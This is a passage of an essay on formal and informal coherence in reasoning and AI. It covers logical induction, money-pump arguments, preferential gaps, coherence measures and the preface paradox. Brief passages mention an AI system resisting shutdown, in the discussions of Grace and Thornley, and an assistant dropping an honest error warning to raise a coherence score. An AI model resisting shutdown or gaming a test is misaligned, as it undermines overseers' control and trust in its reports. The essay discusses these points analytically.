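TradingFirm combines all polynomial-time traders into one. It lists them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and cutting off any program that overruns. On day n it includes the first n traders on the list. Each trader appears once for every whole-number budget, and trader k with budget b gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. These weights limit the traders' combined losses to 2. If any one trader could exploit the market, its gains would eventually exceed the others' losses by any amount, so the firm would exploit the market too.

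Each day the algorithm passes the firm's strategy to MarketMaker and publishes the resulting prices. Since the firm can never gain more than 1 in total, it does not exploit the market, and so no polynomial-time trader does either.

### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion, usually by describing a trader that would get rich if the property failed. For example, each price must converge, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

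The prices are coherent in the limit. The price of every theorem approaches 1, the prices of statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute settle strictly between 0 and 1, and together the limiting prices fit a single probability distribution. This is a modest achievement by itself, because an earlier algorithm by Abram Demski also has this property, and a reasoner could have it while giving absurd prices to every statement until it found a proof.

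The stronger results concern theorems that have not yet been proved. Suppose an efficient program can write out a series of theorems whose proofs get longer so quickly that the prover doesn't prove the nth theorem until long after day n. The price of the nth theorem on day n still approaches 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures before he could prove them.

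A logical inductor also learns how statements relate to one another. If a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, then for large n the inductor's prices for the three possible outputs on the nth input add up to nearly 1 by day n, even though the inductor cannot yet tell which output is correct. A logical inductor therefore eventually stops making the party assistant's mistake of giving 0.6 to both a statement and its negation. Where it can find no pattern, it falls back on frequencies. For example, it gives about 0.1 to the claim that a distant digit of pi is a 7, provided that those digits are as unpredictable as they seem. It also learns to trust its own later prices.

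A logical inductor is also well calibrated. About 80% of the statements it prices near 0.8 are true in the long run, as long as that proportion settles down. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a case where it does not. The statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and those in each block are either all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit of pi. A price of 0.5 is right for every statement, but just after a long true block, most of the statements priced at 0.5 so far will have turned out true.

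### What the theorems leave open

The criterion does not constrain the prices on any single day. If someone sets every price in a logical inductor to 0 on day 23, it is still a logical inductor, because traders can make only a finite profit from one bad day.

It is also impossible, in general, to calculate how long to wait for good prices. Suppose a formula gave, for any statement, the days by which its price must have passed 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on if the statement is provable. One could then search for a proof while checking the prices. If the statement is provable, the search would eventually find a proof. If it is not, its price would settle below 1 and so eventually miss one of the deadlines. This procedure would decide whether any given statement is provable, which no algorithm can do.

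Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not for practical use. The algorithm is extremely slow, and its user cannot direct it to concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) describes the larger goal as a complete decision theory that takes into account the resources that computation uses. Still, logical induction establishes that a computer program can meet a demanding standard of coherence without being logically omniscient.

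### Standards for real systems

A standard for real systems has to apply at a definite date and allow for some ignorance. One option is to measure the degree of incoherence with the score ℓ(p), a bettor's guaranteed profit per unit staked. For mathematical statements, this score depends on which outcomes the tester treats as possible. For example, a system might assign 0.50 to "8,051 is not prime" and 0.99 to the conjunction of that statement and the lemma. A tester who applies only the conjunction rule finds an incoherence of 0.245, because moving both answers by that amount, to 0.745, would repair the violation. A tester who has done the arithmetic allows only one outcome, in which both statements are true, and finds an incoherence of 0.50. If the tester knows all the relevant mathematics, the score is the system's largest error, so testing for coherence in this way requires knowing the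 right answers.

A useful test therefore uses only events whose relations are easy to recognize. Andrews suggests building the events from a known list of outcomes, such as combinations of rain and sun in different cities, so that the tester knows in advance how they are related. If a system gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, limited computing power is a poor explanation. This is probably the most practical standard for present systems, although passing such a test is only weak evidence of coherence on harder questions.

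Another option is to require coherence only against bettors of limited power. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their framework does not depend on polynomial time. Restricting traders to linear time, for example, would produce a less capable inductor that runs faster. A practical test could fix a class of betting programs, a number of rounds and a maximum loss. A credence of 0.1 about a digit of pi that none of the programs could calculate would not count against a system, but a recurring error that a simple program could detect would. The theorems about logical inductors do not guarantee that any system would pass, because they set no limit on losses by a given date. Passing would also be little evidence that the system could withstand stronger bettors. The logical induction algorithm simulates the traders it has to withstand, so it needs more computing power than they have.

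Arbital predicts that people will not be able to foresee any specific, large violation of coherence in an advanced system. If a person can work out where the system will go wrong, the system should be able to work it out too, and a violation large enough to notice should be worth fixing. Arbital allows for one possible exception, a predictable inconsistency so harmless that removing it is not worth even a little computing power. It also describes it as plausible that advanced systems will obey some bounded version of the probability axioms, but does not rely on this because nobody has said what that version is.

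The lemma example suggests another. Suppose a woman multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, the smaller of which ends in 3, and shows a system the product. She asks how likely it is that the smaller prime factor ends in 3. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often, so a sensible answer is 0.25. She then reveals the two primes and asks how likely it is that they are the factors and that the smaller factor ends in 3. The system multiplies them, confirms that they are the factors, and answers 0.99. She could predict this large violation before asking anything, and the system could not have avoided it by any known method, because no existing computer can factor a number that large. Arbital's prediction is more plausible for questions that nobody has designed using secret information. A system could protect its money by refusing to bet against whoever chose the number, but its credences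 would still be incoherent.

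## Must a system's preferences fit together too?

Coherent credences do not settle what a system should do. Two assistants can agree that the chance of rain is 0.6 and still recommend different venues, because one minds a wet party more than the other does. The standard account of how such preferences should fit together comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which give a probability to each possible outcome. Holding the party in the garden is a lottery between a dry party and a wet one. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one result. Two of its four axioms, completeness and transitivity, are already familiar. They now apply to lotteries, and transitivity covers indifference as well as preference. The other two are:

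- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other chance above zero.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. No outcome is so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else at any odds.

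Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The party example shows how preferences determine utilities. The best outcome, a dry garden party, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, a wet one, gets 0. The hall's utility is the chance of dry weather at which the assistant is indifferent between the garden and the hall. With the utilities used earlier (100, 60 and 10), this is (60 − 10)/(100 − 10) = 5/9. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists. Independence lets us replace the hall, wherever it appears in a larger lottery, with a 5/9 chance of the best outcome. Every lottery then reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, and the assistant prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

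The argument that an agent loses something by breaking an axiom rests on examples in which a trader takes the agent's money. The theorem itself does not establish that loss.

### Circular taxi rides

Arbital describes an agent in Berkeley that will pay $50 for a taxi to San Francisco because it prefers San Francisco. Once there, it will pay $50 to go to San Jose, and then another $50 to return to Berkeley, so it ends up where it started after spending $150. No utility function fits these preferences, because each city would need a higher utility than the one before. The example assumes that the agent's desire for money is stable even though its taste in cities is not.

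As Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments*, an agent that can plan ahead escapes this version. Suppose it knows that it will get exactly these three offers, each only if it accepts the previous one. It can see that if it took the second ride, to San Jose, it would then go on to Berkeley. It prefers to stay in San Francisco, so it takes the first ride and refuses the second, having paid $50 for a change it wanted.

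Gustafsson has another version in which an agent that plans ahead also loses money. A taxi driver makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one. The first is to go away in return for $50, the second is a free ride to San Jose, and the third is a free ride to San Francisco. If the agent refuses all three, it stays in Berkeley for nothing. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer. It would accept the third offer, so refusing the second would lead to San Francisco. It prefers San Jose to San Francisco, so it would accept the second. Refusing the first would therefore lead to San Jose, and the agent would rather be in Berkeley with $50 less, so it pays the driver to go away.

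Gustafsson wants to establish that circular preferences are irrational. One possible situation is enough for that, and he does not claim that anyone is likely to meet such a driver. Predicting that advanced AI systems will lack circular preferences also requires a reason to think that such losses will occur and that something will correct them.

### Paying twice for a switch

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) constructs a similar loss for an agent that violates independence. It uses a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised, with these numbers:

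| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

Most people choose A in the first case and B in the second. Let the utility of getting nothing be 0. The first choice then implies that u($1 million) is greater than 0.9 × u($5 million). The second implies that 0.45 × u($5 million) is greater than 0.5 × u($1 million), and doubling both sides gives the opposite of the first result. The second choice is the same as the first, except for a 50% chance that it never takes place, so independence requires the same answer to both.

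Now suppose a switch is set to A and someone is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the agent gets nothing. If it lands tails, the agent gets the option from the first choice that the switch is set to. Before the flip, the agent faces the second choice, so it pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the agent then faces the first choice and pays another cent to move the switch back to A. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent would have done better to leave the switch alone.

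An agent that foresaw the second payment would not make the first, but a trader could exploit its foresight. Suppose the switch starts at B and the trader offers to glue it there for a cent. The agent knows it will otherwise move the switch to A after tails, so it pays, although it could have kept B for free by not touching the switch.

Alternatively, the agent could make a plan and stick to it. It pays one cent to move the switch to B, leaves it there whatever the coin shows, and gets the lottery it wanted. But after tails it has to pass up a guaranteed million dollars that it would take if it faced the same choice afresh. Gustafsson objects to such plans because he thinks a choice should depend only on the options still open. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues instead that agents can drop independence without becoming exploitable, and that the agents that remain most stable when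 they reflect on themselves may be the ones that drop it. Gustafsson concedes, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, that the versions of independence strong enough for the standard theory need notably stronger assumptions than the weakest version does.

Money pumps also apply to agents whose choices do not match any coherent credences. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. If this reflected their credences, they would have to rate both red and black in the second urn below 50%, which is incoherent. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that under general conditions such agents will pay for something they could have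 kept for free. Unlike many earlier arguments, theirs does not rely on the disputed assumption that an agent expects to choose rationally even after it has made an irrational choice.

### Are there coherence theorems?

Yudkowsky presents the taxi and switch examples as glimpses of a large family of "coherence theorems". A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. On this view, an agent that avoids dominated strategies can be described as maximizing expected utility. He acknowledges that his examples are intuitive arguments and would not satisfy a mathematician as proofs.

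In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem connects axioms to utility functions without mentioning dominated strategies. So does a later theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which also derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but they constrain credences rather than preferences, as does Cox's theorem. The most promising candidate is the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald, which Yudkowsky calls the real argument. Roughly, it establishes that a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it does not apply to an agent whose preferences are incomplete or intransitive.

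Some of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Thornley was attacking a definition of his own. They use "coherence theorem" for any result that links the absence of some self-defeating behaviour to some kind of order in an agent's choices, and many such results exist. Thornley answered that these looser results do not support the conclusion that advanced systems will maximize expected utility. He seems to be right about the theorems. The remaining question is whether money pumps can supply the missing axioms, and the dispute has centred on completeness.

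### An agent with gaps in its preferences

Suppose a family's assistant is choosing a birthday treat. Option A is a party. Option A-minus is the same party with $10 less in the family's account. Option B is a weekend by the sea. The assistant prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between A and B, or between A-minus and B.

This is different from indifference. If the assistant were indifferent between the party and the weekend, the $10 loss in A-minus would make it prefer the weekend. Here the loss makes no difference because the assistant has no exchange rate between parties and weekends. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it as a tie, because A and A-minus would both need the same utility as B, and therefore as each other, even though the assistant prefers A to A-minus.

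A trader can try to exploit the gap. The assistant has booked the party, and the trader offers to exchange it for the weekend. The assistant has no objection, so it agrees. The trader then offers to exchange the weekend for A-minus, and the assistant agrees for the same reason. It now has the party it started with, but it has paid an extra $10.

Yudkowsky's reply to Thornley relied on trades like these. Where an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap one for the other in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and he did not expect the agent to object. But the assistant can object without going against any of its preferences. Thornley proposes that an agent never take an option worse than one it has turned down. The assistant has given up A, so it refuses A-minus and keeps the weekend.

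The rule could cause trouble only if every remaining option was worse than one the assistant had turned down. If the assistant knows the offers in advance, it can foresee this and take the better option while it is still available. The proof assumes that the assistant's strict preferences are transitive. If the assistant does not know the offers in advance, Thornley attributes any loss to its ignorance.

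Gustafsson had already published a more elaborate pump for completeness. In this example, the assistant holds the party and knows that four offers will come in order, ending when it accepts one:

1. Keep the party and pay $10.
2. Keep the party and pay $20.
3. Take the weekend instead.
4. Take the weekend instead and pay $10.

If the assistant refuses every offer, it keeps the party for free. Suppose the gap is wide enough that sums of this size make no difference, and that the assistant never risks a worse outcome without a chance of a better one. At the fourth offer it has no preference, so it might pay $10 for the weekend. Refusing the third offer would create that risk, so it would take the free weekend there. The second offer is then a choice between the party for $20 and the free weekend. It has no preference here either, so it might pay the $20. To rule that out, it accepts the first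 offer and pays $10.

Thornley has since extended his rule to whole plans in a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Under this Caprice Rule, an agent never follows a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something it prefers, and it picks arbitrarily among the rest. The assistant refuses the first two offers because it can still have the party for free. If it refuses the free weekend, it also refuses to pay $10 for the same weekend. It gets the party or the weekend without paying anything.

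Gustafsson rules out this escape by assuming, as with the switch, that only the options still open matter. By the fourth offer the free weekend is gone, and he would treat it as a sunk cost. But an agent that sticks to its plan with the switch has to refuse something it now prefers, whereas an agent with a gap prefers neither option and gives up nothing by letting its past choices decide. Whether or not this is rational, a programmer could build a system that keeps a record of the offers it has refused, so gaps do not force a capable agent into losses.

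Yudkowsky also pointed out that a rock is never exploited, because it wants nothing, and asked for an example of something powerful that avoids dominated strategies without a utility function. Thornley offered an agent like the assistant that is arbitrarily good at getting A when the alternative is A-minus. This answers the logical point but does not describe a working system. Another critic thought that an agent with one gap would hardly differ from an expected utility maximizer. Thornley agreed, but noted that an agent can have any number of gaps and still follow the rule.

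### Can a contract fill the gaps?

Wentworth once defended incomplete preferences, but he and Lorell now argue that an agent that has them can do better, even by its original preferences, if it commits to filling in the gaps.

In their example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Over the evening they get several random offers to exchange their pizza for another, and either can veto an exchange. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. For example, John would veto exchanging mushroom for anchovy, and David would veto exchanging anchovy for pepperoni.

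Before the offers begin, they could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. This might leave them with anchovy too often for John or too seldom for David, so they make the contract random. For example, John's concession might move them from mushroom to anchovy on 20% of evenings, and David's from anchovy to pepperoni on 40%. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his only when a coin lands heads, they have anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom on 20% of evenings, which both of them want.

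Thornley replied that the friends lose out only because they consider each trade by itself. Under the Caprice Rule, a pair who knew that a pepperoni offer would follow would accept the anchovy as a step towards it, without any contract. If they did not know, they would not notice the loss and would have no reason to change. Wentworth answered that people can plan ahead and still not know which offers will come. That is the normal situation outside textbook examples, and it is the one on which the two sides disagree most.

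In the birthday example, suppose the assistant can exchange the party for the weekend, and there is then a 50% chance that it will be offered the party plus $10 in exchange for the weekend. If it makes the first exchange and accepts any later offer, it has an even chance of ending up with the weekend or the party plus $10. One commenter argued that it must prefer this gamble to the party, because the party plus $10 is better than the party and the weekend is no worse.

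Thornley denies this, because having no preference between two things does not make them equally good. He also shows that the commenter's principle leads in a circle. By that principle, the assistant must prefer

- the weekend to a coin flip between the weekend minus $10 and the party plus $10,
- that coin flip to the party,
- the party to a coin flip between the party minus $10 and the weekend plus $10, and
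- that coin flip to the weekend.

Thornley concludes that the principle is wrong. Someone who finds it compelling could equally conclude that there is something wrong with gaps.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument is most convincing when someone else shapes a short-sighted agent, such as a designer who knows how often each offer will come. Even then the designer needs some offers to be likelier than others. Suppose an agent picks A with probability p and B otherwise. Half the time, choosing A means missing an improved A, and half the time choosing B means missing an improved B. Its chance of missing out is

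0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is, so a fixed preference would not lower it. A designer might also want to keep the gaps: Thornley hopes to use them to build systems that do not resist being shut down.

Another commenter suggested that an agent following the Caprice Rule fills the gaps in its preferences anyway, since each choice it makes restricts later ones. Thornley accepts that this may happen after a wide enough range of choices, but thinks it could take a very long time or never happen.

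### Does any behaviour count as coherent?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem. He argues that a robot that does nothing but twitch maximizes utility perfectly if we assign a utility of 1 to exactly what it does, with all its consequences, and 0 to everything else. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about any history of behaviour. Even the taxi passenger is coherent if it wants to ride from city to city.

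Many worries about advanced AI concern goal-directed systems. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) describes these systems as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A utility function can describe both a robot that merely twitches and one that wants to keep twitching for as long as possible, but only the second might resist being switched off. So we can't predict anything about what a system will do from knowing only that it maximizes some utility function. Grace still thinks coherence arguments give some reason to expect goal-directed behaviour.

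Shah's objection is compatible with Thornley's. Thornley fixes the options and asks whether an agent's preferences among them must be complete. Shah points out that someone who sees only the agent's behaviour can describe the options in whatever way makes that behaviour coherent. Gustafsson faces the same difficulty, because an agent could escape any money pump by treating "Berkeley, when I could have stayed for free" as a different outcome from "Berkeley". He therefore treats two outcomes as the same when reason requires indifference between them. This restores the money-pump argument, but someone still has to judge which differences matter, as with the two wordings of the party question.

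One reply to Shah is that if developers grade a system on what it achieves, going round in circles will lower its score, so a preference for circular histories is unlikely to survive training. That is plausible, but the prediction relies on a fact about training that is not in the axioms. Shah has said that he was criticizing coherence arguments used on their own, without assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are likely.

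Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, suggests asking whether a utility function is the most efficient way to predict a system. For the twitching robot, a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly is much shorter than one that models the world and works out which action maximizes a strange utility function. For a chess program, it is usually easier to ask which move would help it win than to trace its code. Shah answered that many people without technical knowledge also predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops have goals, yet these people need not fear that their laptops will take over the world.

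### Preferences over resources

Yudkowsky avoids some of this difficulty by starting with things an agent clearly wants more of. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She now has 5 apples and 1 orange. If she likes apples at all, she would have been better off not trading. Her mistake was to give 4 apples for each orange and then trade oranges away for fewer.

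His other example is a hospital administrator called Robert, who has $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A liver transplant for one child costs $1 million. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and will save 3 lives, and training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and will save an expected 100. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the other two, he spends $1 million to save one life when he could have saved 103 for $110,000. To avoid such waste, he has to act as if a life had a consistent price, for example by buying everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and nothing that costs more. He doesn't need to have a price in mind, and the rule holds only roughly when some options cost more than what is left of his budget.

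This version does allow predictions. Someone who has seen Robert accept options at $400,000 per life and reject them at $600,000 can say what he will do at $200,000. The prediction depends on assuming that he wants to save lives and doesn't care about the money itself. An observer of an unfamiliar AI system would first have to find out what it treats as a resource.

### Random goals and random choices

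A measure that researchers proposed in 2024 avoids assuming any particular goal. It applies to a simplified world with a finite number of states, in which an agent can take certain actions in each state. A policy specifies one action for every state. There are two ways to produce a policy at random. One is to pick an action at random in each state. The other is to pick a random goal, by giving random rewards to different parts of the world, and then to pick a policy that is optimal for that goal. The coherence of a policy π is the ratio

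C(π) = P(π given a random goal) / P(π given random choices).

A score above 1 means that a policy is more likely to come from pursuing a goal than from choosing at random.

For example, a robot that moves between two rooms can stay or leave at each step. It has four policies: settle in the left room, settle in the right room, stay wherever it is, or keep moving back and forth. Choosing a policy at random gives each one a quarter of the time. A random goal gives each room its own reward for every step the robot spends there. The best policy is to go to the better room and stay, so settling in the left room and settling in the right room are each optimal half the time. A policy's score is how often a random goal produces it divided by how often random choice does, so these two each score 0.5/0.25 = 2 and the other two score 0. A utility function over whole histories would fit the robot that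 moves back and forth, but no random goal about rooms produces that policy.

For larger worlds, the researchers estimated the ratio by training a classifier on an equal mix of the two kinds of policy. If the classifier gives a probability q that a policy came from a random goal, the policy's coherence is q/(1 − q), so a q of 0.8 means a score of 4. They tested this on random worlds with ten states and four actions per state, and favoured simple goals by often giving no reward for many of the moves. The most useful clue was how many states the policy stayed in indefinitely. The number of onward routes from the states it reached also helped. These are crude signs of whether an agent goes somewhere worth staying and keeps its options open. The measure still takes too much computation to use on real AI systems.

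The scores also depend on what the random goals reward. If the rewards in the two-room world are for the four steps (staying in either room, or moving in either direction), travelling can be worthwhile in itself. For a very patient robot, moving back and forth is then the best policy in 7 out of 24 cases, and its score rises from 0 to about 1.2.

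## How does informal consistency differ from formal coherence?

The axioms of probability and expected utility leave out much of what people mean when they call someone coherent. People expect at least four other things of one another, and all four also apply to AI systems.

Logical consistency means that outright beliefs do not contradict each other. An assistant is inconsistent if it tells a family both that the village hall has a kitchen and that it doesn't. Three or more beliefs can also contradict each other even when any two of them are compatible. For example, an assistant might believe that the hall is bigger than the barn, the barn is bigger than the school, and the school is bigger than the hall.

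Another is mutual support, where beliefs are reasons for one another instead of merely avoiding conflict. Worsnip's *Coherence* gives the example of a cat with muddy paws. The belief that its paws are muddy fits better with the belief that it has been outside than with the belief that it has not, although neither pair is contradictory. Seeing this requires some knowledge of cats and mud, and the judgment would change if there were a tub of mud in the kitchen. An assistant's beliefs lack mutual support if it believes that the hall's heating has failed and that the hall will be warm on a January night.

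People also expect a system to give the same answer when a question is reworded. The party assistant failed to do this when it switched from the hall to the garden. A system can do this and still have incoherent credences. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that one model's stated confidence moved by only 0.025 on average when they reworded a question, mainly because the model was nearly certain of everything. Its confidences in rival answers to a single question often added up to far more than 1.

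Finally, people expect values to stay recognisable across situations and over time, though no axiom determines how much change is too much. An assistant fails this expectation if it protects the guests' addresses when it writes the invitations but publishes them when it draws a map. Ajayi and colleagues connect stable values with character, and mention the idea that someone whose values change radically has become, in a meaningful sense, a different person.

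### The preface paradox

Avoiding contradictions can conflict with having sensible credences, even though it seems like a minimal requirement. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) describes an author who believes every statement in his new book but admits in the preface that some of them are false. The admission is reasonable because readers found mistakes in his earlier books. But the admission and the statements in the book cannot all be true.

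The author's credences can be perfectly coherent. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims and he is 99% sure of each. His credence that they are all true should be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

so he should be about 95% sure that the book contains a mistake. As with the earlier example of the die, the contradiction appears only when a threshold turns credences into outright beliefs. If he believes whatever he rates above 90%, he believes all 300 claims and also believes that at least one of them is false.

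Makinson tentatively concluded that each belief is rational but the whole set is not, so the author must change something, though it is hard to see what. The author would have to delete 71 claims, each of which he is 99% sure of, to stop believing that the book contains a mistake, and all but ten to believe that the whole book is correct.

In the formal models of outright belief described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a rational agent must believe everything that follows logically from its beliefs. Someone who believes each of 300 claims must then believe that all 300 are true. According to Silva's *The Lockean Thesis*, a common response is to reject this step, because the risk of error grows with each added claim. Twelve independent claims with a probability of 0.9 each have only a 28% chance of all being true. Another option is to reserve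 belief for complete certainty, but then the author would believe very little of his own book. A third is to treat belief and credence as separate attitudes and deny that belief is credence above some threshold.

The same problem arises for an assistant that writes a report of 300 claims and adds that the report probably contains an error. The warning is honest and useful, but a test that counted contradictions would penalize the assistant for including it. The assistant could improve its score by leaving the warning out.

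### Beliefs that support one another

Philosophers have disagreed about what mutual support requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* begins with A. C. Ewing, who in 1934 required every belief in a coherent set to follow logically from the rest. Few real sets of beliefs meet this standard. Suppose a detective believes that John was at the scene of a robbery, owns the type of gun the robber used, and deposited a large sum the next day. None of these beliefs follows from the other two, but together they make a convincing story. In 1946, C. I. Lewis proposed the weaker condition that each belief must be more probable if the others are true.

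In his 1985 theory, Laurence BonJour assesses the coherence of whole systems of belief. He requires a system to be logically consistent. He considers it more coherent if its beliefs do not make one another improbable, if many strong inferences connect them, if it does not split into unrelated parts, and if it leaves few anomalies unexplained. He says little about how to weigh these criteria when they conflict.

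Paul Thagard's theory of coherence is closer to a procedure. If two claims fit together, as a hypothesis fits with what it explains, a reasoner should accept both or reject both. If they conflict, it should accept one and reject the other. The most coherent set of choices satisfies as many of these constraints as possible.

For example, on the morning of the party the assistant learns that the garden chairs are wet, that the street is wet, and that the water supply was off all night. Rain would explain the chairs and the street. The garden sprinkler would explain only the chairs, and it could not have run without water. There are five constraints, which we can count equally:

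- Rain fits with wet chairs.
- Rain fits with a wet street.
- The sprinkler fits with wet chairs.
- Rain and the sprinkler compete as explanations.
- The sprinkler conflicts with the water being off.

If the assistant accepts rain and the three observations but rejects the sprinkler, it satisfies four constraints, the maximum. But it also satisfies four if it accepts the sprinkler and rejects rain and all three observations. Reversing every verdict never changes the score, because the constraints concern only which claims go together. Thagard avoids this absurd result by giving observations some credibility of their own. BonJour also gives a special role to beliefs close to experience. Without some such role for observation or experience, a set of beliefs could be coherent yet have no connection with the world.

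### Measuring mutual support

Several philosophers have tried to express mutual support as a number. Their measures start from credences that already obey the probability axioms, so they describe an additional property. Glass and Olsson independently proposed measuring how far two claims overlap:

P(A and B) / P(A or B).

Shogenji's measure compares the probability that both claims are true with what it would be if they were unrelated:

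P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

These measures can disagree about which claims fit together better. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, imagine two situations in which witnesses report that a man and a woman both attended a party. In the first, he had a 90% chance of going. She tends to avoid him, so her chance was 60% if he went and 90% if he did not. In the second, he had a 10% chance of going. She enjoys his company, so her chance was 50% if he went and 10% if he did not. The overlap measure gives 0.55 for the first situation and 0.26 for the second, while Shogenji's measure gives 0.95 and 3.6. Hartmann and Trpin think the reports clearly fit together better in the second situation, because his presence makes hers more likely.

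### Does a better fit make beliefs more likely to be true?

A story can become more coherent and less probable at the same time. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together poorly. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" explains the oddity, but all three claims together cannot be more probable than the first two. This comparison, however, leaves out the evidence for the claims. If three people each reported one of the claims, the third report could make the whole story more credible than the first two reports alone.

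Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, take such evidence into account and still find a problem. They consider claims that come from independent and equally reliable sources. Let x be the chance that a source reports a claim if it is false, divided by the chance that it reports the claim if it is true. A low x means a good source. Let a₀, a₁ and a₂ be the probabilities, before any reports, that none, one or two of a pair of claims are false. After both reports, the probability that both claims are true is

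a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²).

Bovens and Hartmann compare two pairs of claims:

| | Neither false (a₀) | One false (a₁) | Both false (a₂) | Both true after good reports (x = 0.1) | Both true after poor reports (x = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Second pair | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.29 |

In the second pair, the claims are usually both true or both false. If they are both false, both sources have made a mistake, which rarely happens with good sources. With poor sources, the first pair's higher initial probability matters more.

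If a measure that uses only the probabilities of the claims rates the first pair as more coherent, the second pair is still more likely to be true when the sources are good. If it rates the second pair as more coherent, the first is still more likely to be true when the sources are poor. These pairs did not start with the same chance of being true. Requiring equal starting chances solves the problem for pairs, but not for larger sets. Bovens and Hartmann give two sets of three claims, each set with a starting chance of 0.05. The first set is less likely to be true than the second with good sources (0.61 versus 0.65), but more likely with poor sources (0.17 versus 0.15).

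Bovens and Hartmann suspect that the mistake is to assume that coherence can rank any two sets. Coherence may still be useful as a rule of thumb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all established measures, the more coherent set was usually more probable. Hartmann and Trpin argue that coherence is probably our best guide to truth when we lack more direct evidence.

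Agreement also depends on the quality and independence of the sources. Suppose the chance of rain is 50% and two weather services both forecast rain. If each is right 60% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the chance of rain rises to

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.69.

If both services choose their forecasts by tossing a coin, the chance that a forecast they agree on is right stays at 50%. If the second service copies the first, the chance is 60%, because the second forecast adds no information. Several answers from one language model are partly like the copied forecast, because the same training produced all of them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources. This limit also matters when training a model to agree with itself.

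### Reflective equilibrium

Moral beliefs have to fit together too, but they can't be checked against observations the way beliefs about the weather can. In 1971, John Rawls described a method for making them fit. A person starts with general principles and judgments about particular cases, and revises either whenever they conflict. Reflective equilibrium is the state in which no conflicts remain.

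Suppose the family's assistant follows the principle that it should never reveal one person's plans to another, but also judges that it should warn the parents if their son plans to drive home drunk. It could resolve the conflict by adding an exception for serious danger. The new principle implies that it should tell the family if the grandmother is hiding chest pains. The assistant can keep the principle if that seems right, but otherwise it has to revise the principle again or change its mind about the grandmother.

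The method can lead to more than one result. Another assistant could keep the strict principle, give up its judgment about the son, and also reach an equilibrium. A good fit doesn't guarantee good values either, since the starting judgments might all be cruel. Critics also worry that the justification is circular if principles and judgments support each other.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) review attempts to model the process formally, beginning with Beisbart's work in 2021. They note that these models use very simple sets of beliefs and usually involve no learning. They propose a counterpart for language models, in which a set of answers is coherent if each answer is easy to predict from the others. A computer can estimate this kind of mutual support, but the estimate depends on what the language model can easily predict, and predictability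 may not be a good reason to believe an answer.

### Why be coherent?

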